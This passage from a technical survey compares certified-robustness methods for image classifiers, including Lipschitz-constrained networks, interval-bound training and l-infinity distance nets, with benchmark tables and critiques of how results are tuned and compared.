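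Tuning also affects the figures. When Trockman and Kolter retrained BCOP, its clean accuracy rose from the original 72.2% to 75.1%, while its certified accuracy stayed at 58.3%. They tried five learning rates for each network and kept the one with the best test accuracy, which slightly favours every method they ran over figures copied from other papers. Leino and colleagues found better settings for box constraint propagation on MNIST than the published ones. They lacked the computing power for a full search of their own networks' settings, so those networks might also improve with more tuning.

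### Certified accuracy can rank networks in the wrong order

Benchmark tables score a Lipschitz-constrained network only by its Lipschitz certificate, so they can understate its robustness. On CIFAR-10, the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under PGD is 5.9 points for BCOP, 8.5 for Cayley and 10.8 for GloRo. Part of the gap may be due to weak attacks. AutoAttack, a stronger collection of attacks, lowers Cayley's accuracy under attack from 67.7% to 65.1%, leaving a gap of 6.0 points. Stronger attacks would probably narrow the other two gaps as well.

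The gap is large enough to change which of two methods ranks higher. Trockman and Kolter compared Cayley layers with RKO, an older method that makes a reshaped version of the convolution kernel orthogonal. RKO guarantees a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, but the true constant can be smaller.

| Layer | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Certified | Measured local constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 75.3% | 65.1% | 59.2% | 0.74 |
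| RKO | 74.5% | 66.1% | 57.5% | 0.67 |

The network with RKO layers withstands the attacks on more images but has the lower certified accuracy. The estimates in the last column may explain why. Both certificates use a Lipschitz constant of 1, which is further from the estimated slope for the RKO network. The estimates come from a search for steep parts of the function near images, so they don't give a valid certificate.

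Trockman and Kolter also trained residual networks with limited Lipschitz constants. The best of these kept 73.2% accuracy under AutoAttack at a radius of 36/255, but the residual networks did not improve certified accuracy. The paper's best certified accuracy, 61.1%, came from making the original convolutional network three times as wide and enlarging its kernels.

These networks were also much less accurate than networks trained only to resist attacks. Trockman and Kolter cite a 2020 network, trained on attacked images and additional unlabelled data, that had 91.1% clean accuracy and 72.9% accuracy under attack at radius 0.5, about three and a half times 36/255. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, while certified accuracy is a proven lower bound. Because of this and the different training data, the comparison can't show how much accuracy is lost to certification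 itself. It does show how much accuracy someone choosing between these networks would have given up to get a proof.

### Linear-bound training after 2021

Networks trained with linear bounds no longer appear in the main l2 comparisons. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) compare their network with about ten earlier methods, all of them Lipschitz-constrained. They divide research on certification into Lipschitz methods and randomised smoothing, which adds noise to many copies of an image and takes a vote among the predictions. Smoothing guarantees hold only with high probability, so the results don't belong in the same table as proofs. Someone may have tried linear-bound training at this scale, but there are good reasons to expect it to struggle there.

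The box loss in linear bound propagation can grow with the square root of the number of neurons in a layer. A wider network may be more accurate, but its linear bounds can also be looser under l2 perturbations. The Lipschitz product bound doesn't use boxes, so width doesn't loosen it in this way.

Leino and colleagues also measured the resources needed to train each method on CIFAR-10, using the same layer sizes for all of them. The total times below are calculated from their figures.

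| Training method | Seconds per epoch | Epochs | Total time | Memory per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.8 | 115 | 3.5 minutes | 2.5 MB |
| GloRo | 6.9 | 800 | 1.5 hours | 3.6 MB |
| Box constraint propagation | 47.5 | 200 | 2.6 hours | 12.7 MB |
| Wong et al. | 516.8 | 60 | 8.6 hours | 100.9 MB |

Wong and colleagues' method ran on a different graphics card, so its times are only roughly comparable. Memory use matters more for scaling. A batch of 256 images would need about 26 GB with linear bounds and 0.9 GB with GloRo. On Tiny-ImageNet, Leino and colleagues could not run the linear-bound method because it needed too much memory. Box constraint propagation ran there but used 715 MB per image, compared with 10 MB for GloRo.

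Training with bound propagation is better suited to l-infinity perturbations. Leino and colleagues note that the product bound is loose in that setting, whereas other certification methods work well.

### Lipschitz-constrained networks in 2026

The table gives results from Hu and colleagues for networks trained without generated images. BRONet is an orthogonal network from 2025. AOL and SLL are earlier 1-Lipschitz layers. All accuracies are percentages.

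| Data set | Network | Parameters | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AOL | 136M | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68M | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 64M | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256M | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | SLL | 236M | 47.8 | 36.7 | 28.3 | 22.2 |
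| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68M | 54.3 | 40.2 | 29.1 | 20.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 64M | 53.3 | 41.3 | 30.5 | 21.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256M | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | SLL | 1.1B | 32.1 | 23.2 | 16.8 | 12.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | 75M | 41.2 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 64M | 42.5 | 32.0 | 21.8 | 15.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 256M | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |

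LipNeXt has the highest certified accuracy at 36/255 on all three data sets. On CIFAR-10, it leads BRONet by only 0.6 points when the networks are about the same size, and BRONet has slightly higher clean accuracy. The lead on Tiny-ImageNet is 3 points.

At a radius of 108/255 on CIFAR-10, AOL's certified accuracy is 3.1 points higher than that of the better LipNeXt network, but its clean accuracy is much lower. Brau and colleagues describe a training loss, introduced with AOL, that has a temperature setting. Higher temperatures raise certified accuracy at large radii but lower clean accuracy. A ranking at one radius can therefore reflect which radius each group chose to train for.

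More parameters don't always improve certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the larger LipNeXt network has lower certified accuracy than the smaller one at radii of 72/255 and 108/255. Hu and colleagues attribute this kind of decline to overfitting on a small data set. On Tiny-ImageNet, the SLL network has 17 times as many parameters as the smaller LipNeXt network, but its certified accuracy at 36/255 is 8.8 points lower.

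Earlier Lipschitz methods did poorly on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and over a million training images. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each of two radii, again without generated images.

| Network | Parameters | Clean / certified, radius 36/255 | Clean / certified, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51M | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86M | 49.3% / 37.6% | – |
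| LipNeXt | 1B | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2B | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a perturbation of radius 1, spread evenly, changes each value by about 0.66 of a brightness step. A radius of 36/255 on CIFAR-10 allows about the same change per value. Training the 2-billion-parameter network for radius 1 instead of 36/255 lowers clean accuracy by 16 points, and the network certifies little more than half of the images it classifies correctly.

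Hu and colleagues trained further networks on 400 of the ImageNet classes to see how accuracy depends on size, and certified them at radius 1. Widening a 32-layer network enough to double its parameters raised certified accuracy by 1.6 to 2.0 points each time, from 22.9% at 64 million parameters to 30.0% at a billion. Adding depth helped less, and certified accuracy stopped rising between 64 and 128 layers.

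Hu and colleagues report no attack results for LipNeXt, so it isn't known how far its certified accuracy lies below its attack ceiling.

### How LipNeXt reaches a billion parameters

Instead of converting free parameters into orthogonal weights at every training step, as most earlier layers do, LipNeXt stores an orthogonal matrix $X$ and updates it directly:

$$X \leftarrow X\exp(\Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is a small skew-symmetric matrix computed from the gradient. The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal, so the product remains orthogonal. Large networks train with small steps, which means that a few terms of the exponential's series are enough. For the smallest steps, LipNeXt uses $I+\Delta+\Delta^2/2$. A hand calculation shows that this stretches no direction by more than two parts in ten million per update. The errors can accumulate, so the program replaces $X$ with the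 nearest orthogonal matrix at the end of each epoch.

LipNeXt also avoids convolutions, which take a lot of computation to make orthogonal. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wraparound edges preserves length only if it shifts the image and possibly reverses its sign, so they use shifts instead. One sixteenth of the channels move by one pixel in each of four directions, the rest stay in place, and orthogonal matrices mix the channels before and after. Without the shifts, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 falls from 73.2% to 53.6%, because the network can't combine information from different parts of the image.

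These operations are mostly matrix multiplications, and they remain stable in a 16-bit number format that graphics cards process quickly. On eight H100 cards, the billion-parameter network takes 8.9 minutes per ImageNet epoch, compared with 10.5 minutes for the 86-million-parameter BRONet. However, the lower precision could make the certificates unsound. Brau and colleagues point out that when training uses reduced precision, the validity of the network's Lipschitz constant depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline, not just the certification step.

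### Results with generated training images

Several groups have enlarged the CIFAR training sets with images from diffusion models, which learn to generate new images resembling the originals. Hu and colleagues report the following accuracies, in percent, for networks trained with such images.

| Data set | Network | Parameters | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
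|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cayley | 68M | 86.7 | 77.7 | 66.9 | 54.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68M | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256M | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512M | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Cayley | 68M | 61.1 | 48.7 | 37.8 | 27.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68M | 61.6 | 49.1 | 37.7 | 27.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256M | 62.1 | 51.2 | 38.5 | 27.5 |
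| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 512M | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |

Adding the generated images to the training data raises the CIFAR-10 certified accuracy of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt network by 6.0 points at radius 36/255 and by 11.6 points at 108/255. Both gains are larger than LipNeXt's lead over BRONet when the two train on the same data. Comparing a method trained with generated images to one trained without them is therefore weak evidence of which method is better.

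Certified accuracy also depends heavily on model size, training data and training methods, as results for the older Cayley layers show. An earlier Cayley network with 21 million parameters and no generated images certified 61.4% at 36/255. With more parameters, generated images and newer training methods, Cayley layers certify 77.7%, which is more than the 73.2% for LipNeXt trained without generated images. Hu and colleagues list seven earlier kinds of Lipschitz-constrained network trained with generated images, each with 59 to 83 million parameters. All seven certify between 76.4% and 78.3% at 36/255, so the type of layer makes little difference once data and size are similar.

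On CIFAR-100, doubling LipNeXt's parameters to reach its largest size raises certified accuracy by 4.0 points at radius 36/255 but by less than one point at each larger radius. Hu and colleagues do not report the spread over repeated training runs, so it is hard to judge whether the 4.0-point gain would recur.

Generated images also raise BRONet's certified accuracy on ImageNet, from 37.6% to 40.7% at 36/255. The 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt network, which is 23 times as large and was trained without generated images, scores half a point higher. The gains from more data may slow, however. Brau and colleagues cite measurements on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% in certified accuracy, so each further gain of that size needs twice as many images as the last.

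### Transformers

Transformers are the architecture behind most large language models and many image models. Brau and colleagues state in their tutorial that, to their knowledge, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional models.

Attention, which lets a transformer combine information from different parts of its input, is the obstacle for a Lipschitz certificate. It computes weighted averages of its inputs, and the weights depend on products of those inputs. Its slope can therefore grow without limit, so no finite Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs. For example, suppose that the input consists of three numbers, $0$, $t$ and $-t$, and that all the layer's weight matrices equal 1. The slope of the first output with respect to the first input is then $(2t^2+1)/3$, which is 1 for $t=1$ and 67 for $t=10$.

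Researchers have modified attention to give it a finite Lipschitz constant. One version replaces the dot products with squared distances, but its bound worsens as the input gets longer. Another, LipsFormer, replaces every transformer component that has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues consider these designs better suited to stabilising training than to certification. LipNeXt borrows the layout of recent transformer-like networks but uses fixed shifts in place of attention.

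## Certified accuracy on image benchmarks under per-pixel perturbations

Under l-infinity perturbations, the best method depends on the radius. On CIFAR-10, ReLU networks trained with interval bounds reach up to 65% certified accuracy when every pixel value can change by up to 2/255, compared with 57% for SortNet, a network with Lipschitz constant 1 in the l-infinity norm. At 8/255, SortNet reaches 40% and the ReLU networks reach 36%. The networks that perform best under l2 perturbations control their Lipschitz constant in the l2 norm, and converting their certificates to the l-infinity norm greatly reduces the certified radius.

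### What an l2 certificate is worth per pixel

An l2 certificate covers every l-infinity perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ only if its radius is at least $\sqrt d\,\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the number of values in the image.

| Data set | Values per image | l-infinity radius | l2 radius needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 2/255 | 111/255, or 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 443/255, or 1.74 |
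| Tiny-ImageNet | 12,288 | 1/255 | 111/255, or 0.43 |

The largest l2 radius in Hu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results is 108/255, just short of the 111/255 needed to cover changes of 2/255 per value. Among their networks trained without generated images, AOL has the highest certified accuracy at that radius, 49.0%. Extrapolating linearly from its accuracies at 72/255 (56.4%) and 108/255 gives about 48% at 111/255. The same calculation gives about 55% for the largest LipNeXt network, which was trained with generated images. Both figures are hand estimates, not published results. On Tiny-ImageNet, the best LipNeXt network certifies 18.0% at 108/255, so it would certify slightly less at 1/255 per value.

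Certifying a per-pixel perturbation of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 requires an l2 radius of 443/255, four times the largest radius in those results. A straight line through AOL's last two certified accuracies reaches zero at about 346/255. The real curve may flatten before then, but probably few images would remain certified at 443/255.

The conversion from l2 to l-infinity is somewhat pessimistic. If the margin is linear with slope $g$, an l-infinity perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ can lower it by at most $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$, but the conversion allows for a drop of $\varepsilon\sqrt d\,\|g\|_2$. The two are equal only if all the entries of $g$ have the same absolute value. If the entries look like random Gaussian numbers, $\|g\|_1$ is about $0.8\sqrt d\,\|g\|_2$, so certifying an l-infinity radius of 2/255 would need an l2 radius of only 88/255. That would raise AOL's estimated certified accuracy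 from 48% to about 53%.

### Interval training with a separate verifier

A box represents the set of allowed l-infinity perturbations exactly at the input, and most research on training with bound propagation now uses this norm. The leading methods train an ordinary ReLU network with a loss based on interval bounds, then check it with a verifier that combines linear bounds with branch and bound. Because the verifier proves robustness, the training loss doesn't have to be a valid bound.

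In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) put the main methods into one library and retuned them. IBP (interval bound propagation) training is the interval training described earlier. CROWN-IBP training uses the tighter CROWN-IBP bound in the loss. A later version bounds the loss directly instead of each class's margin, which saves time when there are many classes.

The other methods mix intervals with attacks because full interval bounds restrict the network heavily. SABR runs PGD to find a nearly worst-case input, then passes only a small box around that input through the network. TAPS splits the network in two, with intervals for the first part and PGD for the second. Intervals overestimate the damage and PGD underestimates it, so the errors partly cancel. STAPS combines TAPS with SABR's small box. MTL-IBP simply takes a weighted average of two losses,

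$$(1-\tau)\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{PGD}}+\tau\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{IBP}},$$

where a smaller $\tau$ restricts the network less.

Mao and colleagues trained the same seven-layer convolutional architecture with every method. The table gives each method's CIFAR-10 accuracies in percent. The attack ceiling is computed from both PGD and counterexamples found during branch and bound.

| Training | Clean, 2/255 | Ceiling, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Ceiling, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
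|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 | 56.10 | 55.99 | 48.51 | 35.48 | 35.28 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 | 57.28 | 57.11 | 48.25 | 32.77 | 32.59 |
| SABR | 77.86 | 65.56 | 63.61 | 52.71 | 36.11 | 35.34 |
| TAPS | 74.44 | 62.62 | 61.27 | 49.96 | 35.69 | 35.25 |
| STAPS | 77.05 | 66.09 | 64.21 | 51.49 | 35.54 | 35.11 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 67.69 | 64.41 | 54.28 | 36.02 | 35.41 |

Certified accuracy is at most 3.3 points below its upper limit at 2/255 and at most 0.8 points below it at 8/255, so better bounds from the verifier could add little for these networks. Under l2 perturbations, the Lipschitz certificates in the previous section fell 6 to 11 points short of accuracy under PGD.

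The newer methods have much higher certified accuracy than plain IBP at 2/255, but at 8/255 five of the six methods are within 0.3 points of each other. Mao and colleagues also trained networks only on attacked images. These networks reach 89% clean accuracy at 2/255, but their certified accuracy appears as roughly zero because the verifier certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Ten failures are statistically compatible with a true share of certifiable images as high as 26%.

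A tighter bound in the training loss doesn't reliably produce a better network. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) states that training with tighter relaxations consistently does worse than training with intervals, and cites research attributing this to a loss that is discontinuous and harder to optimize. CROWN-IBP's results fit this claim at 8/255, where it is 2.7 points below plain IBP, but not at 2/255, where it is 1.1 points ahead. CROWN-IBP is only a partial test of the claim because it uses intervals to compute the ranges of its hidden units.

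### Neurons that measure distance

To use a Lipschitz certificate under l-infinity perturbations without the conversion, a network needs a small Lipschitz constant in that norm. For a linear layer, this constant is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. If it is at most 1, the weights of a neuron with 5,120 inputs can average at most 1/5,120 in absolute value. One earlier design, which combines constrained linear layers with sorting activations, certified only 2.0% of MNIST images at radius 0.3.

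Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons*, replaced the weighted sum altogether. (Bohang Zhang, their first author, is not the Huan Zhang who developed CROWN.) A neuron in their distance nets computes

$$u(x)=\|x-w\|_\infty+b,$$

which is the largest difference between an input and the corresponding weight, plus a bias. With weights $(0.2,\,0.9)$, no bias and inputs $(0.5,\,0.5)$, the differences are 0.3 and 0.4, so the output is 0.4. The neuron needs no ReLU because the distance is already nonlinear.

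If each input changes by at most $\varepsilon$, each difference changes by at most $\varepsilon$, and so does the largest difference. Every neuron's output in the layer therefore changes by at most $\varepsilon$. The same argument applies to each later layer, so the whole network has an $\ell_\infty$ Lipschitz constant of at most 1, whatever its width, depth or weights.

The certified radius is half the margin between the top two class scores. A perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ can lower the top score by $\varepsilon$ and raise another by $\varepsilon$, so the margin can shrink by $2\varepsilon$. Certifying an image at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ therefore requires a margin above 16/255, or about 0.063.

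These networks are hard to train. Only the input with the largest difference affects a neuron's output, so almost all gradients are zero, and Zhang, Cai and colleagues found that ordinary training updated fewer than 1% of the parameters in an epoch. They began with an $\ell_p$ distance at $p=8$, where every input affects the output, gradually raised $p$ to 1,000, and finished with the true $\ell_\infty$ distance. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 33.30% certified accuracy at 8/255, about the same as the best CROWN-IBP network of the time (33.38%), but its clean accuracy was higher (56.8% compared with 46.3%).

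A hybrid version puts a small ordinary network on top of the distance layers. No output of the distance layers can move by more than $\varepsilon$, so the possible outputs lie in a box of the kind that interval bounds take as input. The hybrid's certified accuracy was 35.42%, though its clean accuracy fell to 50.8%.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets*, traced the weak results to the training procedure. A layer of $\ell_p$ neurons with $d$ inputs has l-infinity constant $d^{1/p}$, and these constants multiply across layers. For the six-layer CIFAR-10 network at $p=8$, the product is 568. The hinge loss used at that stage penalises margins below a threshold that makes sense only for a network with constant 1. Early in training, many images had margins above the threshold without being robust, and their margins collapsed as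 $p$ rose. By the end, only 1.62% of training images had margins above it.

The remedy is to start training with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which keeps rewarding larger margins without a threshold. As $p$ grows, cross-entropy is gradually replaced by a hinge loss that applies only to correctly classified images. This raised the certified accuracy of distance nets at 8/255 from 33.30% to 40.06% with no change in architecture, so their first results were well below what the architecture could achieve.

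### Perfect certificates in theory

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also proved that distance nets can, in principle, certify every image in a training set. If images with different labels are always more than $2r$ apart in the l-infinity norm, a two-layer distance net with one hidden neuron per image can classify all of them correctly and certify each at radius $r$. Each hidden neuron outputs the distance to one stored image. For each class, the second layer then computes the negative of the distance to the nearest stored image in that class. At a stored image, the correct class scores 0 and every other class scores below $-2r$, so half the margin exceeds $r$.

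The usual benchmarks easily meet this condition. For CIFAR-10, $r$ is 0.106, more than three times 8/255, and for MNIST it is 0.369, compared with the usual radius of 0.3. The theorem resembles Leino and colleagues' theorem on global constants, but it provides a specific network of known size.

By contrast, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues cite a proof that there is a data set of three points on which interval bounds can't certify perfect accuracy at the separation radius for any ordinary network made of linear layers and activations. They conclude that distance nets have a fundamental advantage.

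That advantage may matter little for the benchmark results. The construction is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which memorises its training images, and the theorem doesn't cover accuracy on new ones. The negative result concerns certification by intervals, whereas the ReLU networks in the table above were verified with branch and bound, which can prove that any robust image is robust, given enough time. But training with interval losses may push a network towards functions that intervals can certify, so the negative result could affect the benchmark results indirectly.

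### The lead at 2/255 and at 8/255

The next table compares SortNet, a 2022 network that also uses l-infinity distances, with the best recent results for ReLU networks. Melis and colleagues report the figures for SortNet, AD-CERT and CC-DIST. AD-CERT, their own method, first trains a teacher network on attacked images, then trains a student to match the teacher's predictions on clean images even when the student's own input is attacked. An interval loss keeps the student easy to certify. CC-DIST, also from 2026, makes the student match the teacher's internal features instead. The other four rows come from *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, in which Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) retuned older methods with an automated search. The search produced several settings for each method, and the table shows one per radius.

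| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, retuned | 69.18 | 55.99 | 50.98 | 35.35 |
| CROWN-IBP, retuned | 76.33 | 60.94 | 52.47 | 34.41 |
| SABR, retuned | 80.15 | 64.44 | 54.93 | 34.96 |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.87 | 64.54 | 54.18 | 35.27 |
| CC-DIST | 81.55 | 64.60 | 55.13 | 35.52 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 | 65.08 | 53.69 | 35.84 |
| SortNet | 67.72 | 56.94 | 54.84 | 40.39 |

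At 8/255, SortNet has 4.6 points higher certified accuracy than AD-CERT and also higher clean accuracy. Retuned SABR has almost the same clean accuracy as SortNet, but its certified accuracy is 5.4 points lower. At 2/255, SortNet's certified accuracy is 8.1 points lower than AD-CERT's, and retuned CROWN-IBP has higher clean and certified accuracy than SortNet. SortNet's certified accuracy at 2/255 is about the same as the hand estimate for the largest LipNeXt network, but that network has 25 points higher clean accuracy and was trained with extra images.

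At 8/255, a better verifier couldn't raise the other networks' certified accuracy to SortNet's, because certified accuracy can't exceed accuracy under attack. That limit is 36.7% for AD-CERT's network and at most 36.2% for the six methods Mao and colleagues tested. SortNet's certified accuracy is also higher than the 35.9% that Mao and colleagues measured under attack for a network trained on PGD images, though that network classifies 79% of clean images correctly.

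SortNet doesn't lead on the other data sets. On Tiny-ImageNet at 1/255 it certifies 18.2%, compared with 28.2% for AD-CERT and 30.7% for Kaulen and colleagues' retuned MTL-IBP. On MNIST it trails the best ReLU networks by less than a percentage point at both 0.1 and 0.3. All the leading methods certify close to 94% at the larger radius.

### Why the radius matters

Part of the explanation is that interval training restricts the network more as the radius grows. Wider boxes at the input produce wider boxes at every layer, and the network loses some of its ability to separate classes in order to limit their width. Between 2/255 and 8/255, AD-CERT's clean accuracy falls by 25.5 points and its certified accuracy by 29.2, while SortNet's fall by 12.9 and 16.6. SortNet's Lipschitz constant is 1 whatever the radius, so the constraint already reduces its accuracy substantially at 2/255.

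Branch and bound also helps more at small radii. Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks with published settings and certified them with CROWN alone. At 2/255, MTL-IBP reached 50.1% certified accuracy, compared with the 63.2% its developers reported with branch and bound. At 8/255, it reached 32.3%, compared with 35.4%. The gains of about 13 and 3 points are approximate because the networks came from separate training runs. They suggest that at 2/255 a designer can relax the interval loss to gain clean accuracy and use branch and bound to tighten the looser bounds that result. At 8/255, branch and bound tightens the bounds too little for this to work.

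Architecture may also account for some of the difference. The ReLU networks use convolutions and batch normalisation, whereas both papers on distance nets used fully connected layers with 5,120 neurons each. Distance nets can use only the shifting step of batch normalisation, because rescaling the outputs would break the Lipschitz guarantee. Melis and colleagues cite the sparse gradients of distance nets as another practical obstacle. None of these comparisons varies one factor at a time, so the size of each effect is unknown.

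### Unequal tuning

Mao and colleagues criticise researchers in certified training for copying rivals' results, even when those rivals used a different verifier or time limit, and for tuning their own methods more carefully than the baselines. They also found errors in how several implementations updated batch normalisation statistics. After they fixed these problems, IBP's certified accuracy at 2/255 rose from 52.85% to 55.99%, and MTL-IBP's lead over IBP shrank from 10.4 to 8.4 points.

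These figures are still sensitive to the training setup. When Melis and colleagues (2026) reran CC-DIST with AD-CERT's settings and teacher, its certified accuracy at 2/255 was 59.8%, almost five points below its published result. They acknowledge that further tuning might reduce the difference.

Kaulen and colleagues object to comparing methods at a single setting, because the ranking then depends on which trade-off between clean and certified accuracy each group chose. For each method and radius, they ran 300 training trials and kept the settings that no other setting beat on both measures. At 2/255, SABR gave the best results when clean accuracy had priority, and MTL-IBP had the highest certified accuracy by a small margin. At 8/255, even plain IBP remained competitive for some trade-offs, and they conclude that progress at large radii has stalled.

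They also criticise the common practice of tuning on the test images, though they followed it in their main experiments to keep their results comparable. When they instead tuned on a held-out fifth of the training set, every method did worse at 2/255. Having fewer training images may explain some of the drop. Published accuracies are therefore probably too high, but this affects a comparison only if some methods were tuned more heavily on the test images than others.

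SortNet's figures come from its original paper, and neither Mao and colleagues nor Kaulen and colleagues retuned it. Its lead at 8/255 is more convincing because the competing methods had more tuning. Retuning might shrink its deficit at 2/255, but matching AD-CERT would take a gain of more than 7.0 points, the largest that retuning produced at that radius (for CROWN-IBP). Differences among the top ReLU methods are much less certain. Kaulen and colleagues treat gaps of up to half a point as noise, based on repeated training runs, and AD-CERT leads Mao and colleagues' MTL-IBP by only 0.43 points at 8/255.

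### A verifier on one side only

Certifying the ReLU networks also took far more computation. In Mao and colleagues' results for MTL-IBP at 2/255, the attacks failed on 3.3% of the test images, but the verifier could not prove them robust. If it used the full 1,000 seconds on each of those 328 images, it spent 91 hours on them without a result. Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 hours to verify their selected MTL-IBP settings at this radius. A limit of 100 seconds per image reduced this to 208 hours and did not change which settings were finally selected.

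With CROWN alone, the published settings for IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP certify between 46.3% and 54.0% at 2/255. All four are below the 56.9% that SortNet certifies with only a forward pass per image. The ranking at 2/255 thus depends on whether branch and bound is allowed. But the comparison puts SABR and MTL-IBP at a disadvantage, because their developers chose settings for a slow verifier, and different settings might do better with CROWN. Kaulen and colleagues recommend that future work aim for networks that take little compute to verify, which would make the two approaches easier to compare.

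Giving SortNet a stronger verifier would also make the comparison more even. The first distance net had 37.5% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 and 33.3% certified accuracy, so a perfect verifier could have added at most 4.2 points. A similar gain for SortNet at 2/255 would bring it to about 61%, still below the best ReLU networks. Branch and bound would also be difficult to apply to distance nets, because one hidden layer with 5,120 inputs and 5,120 neurons computes 26 million absolute differences, and the verifier might have to split each one into cases.
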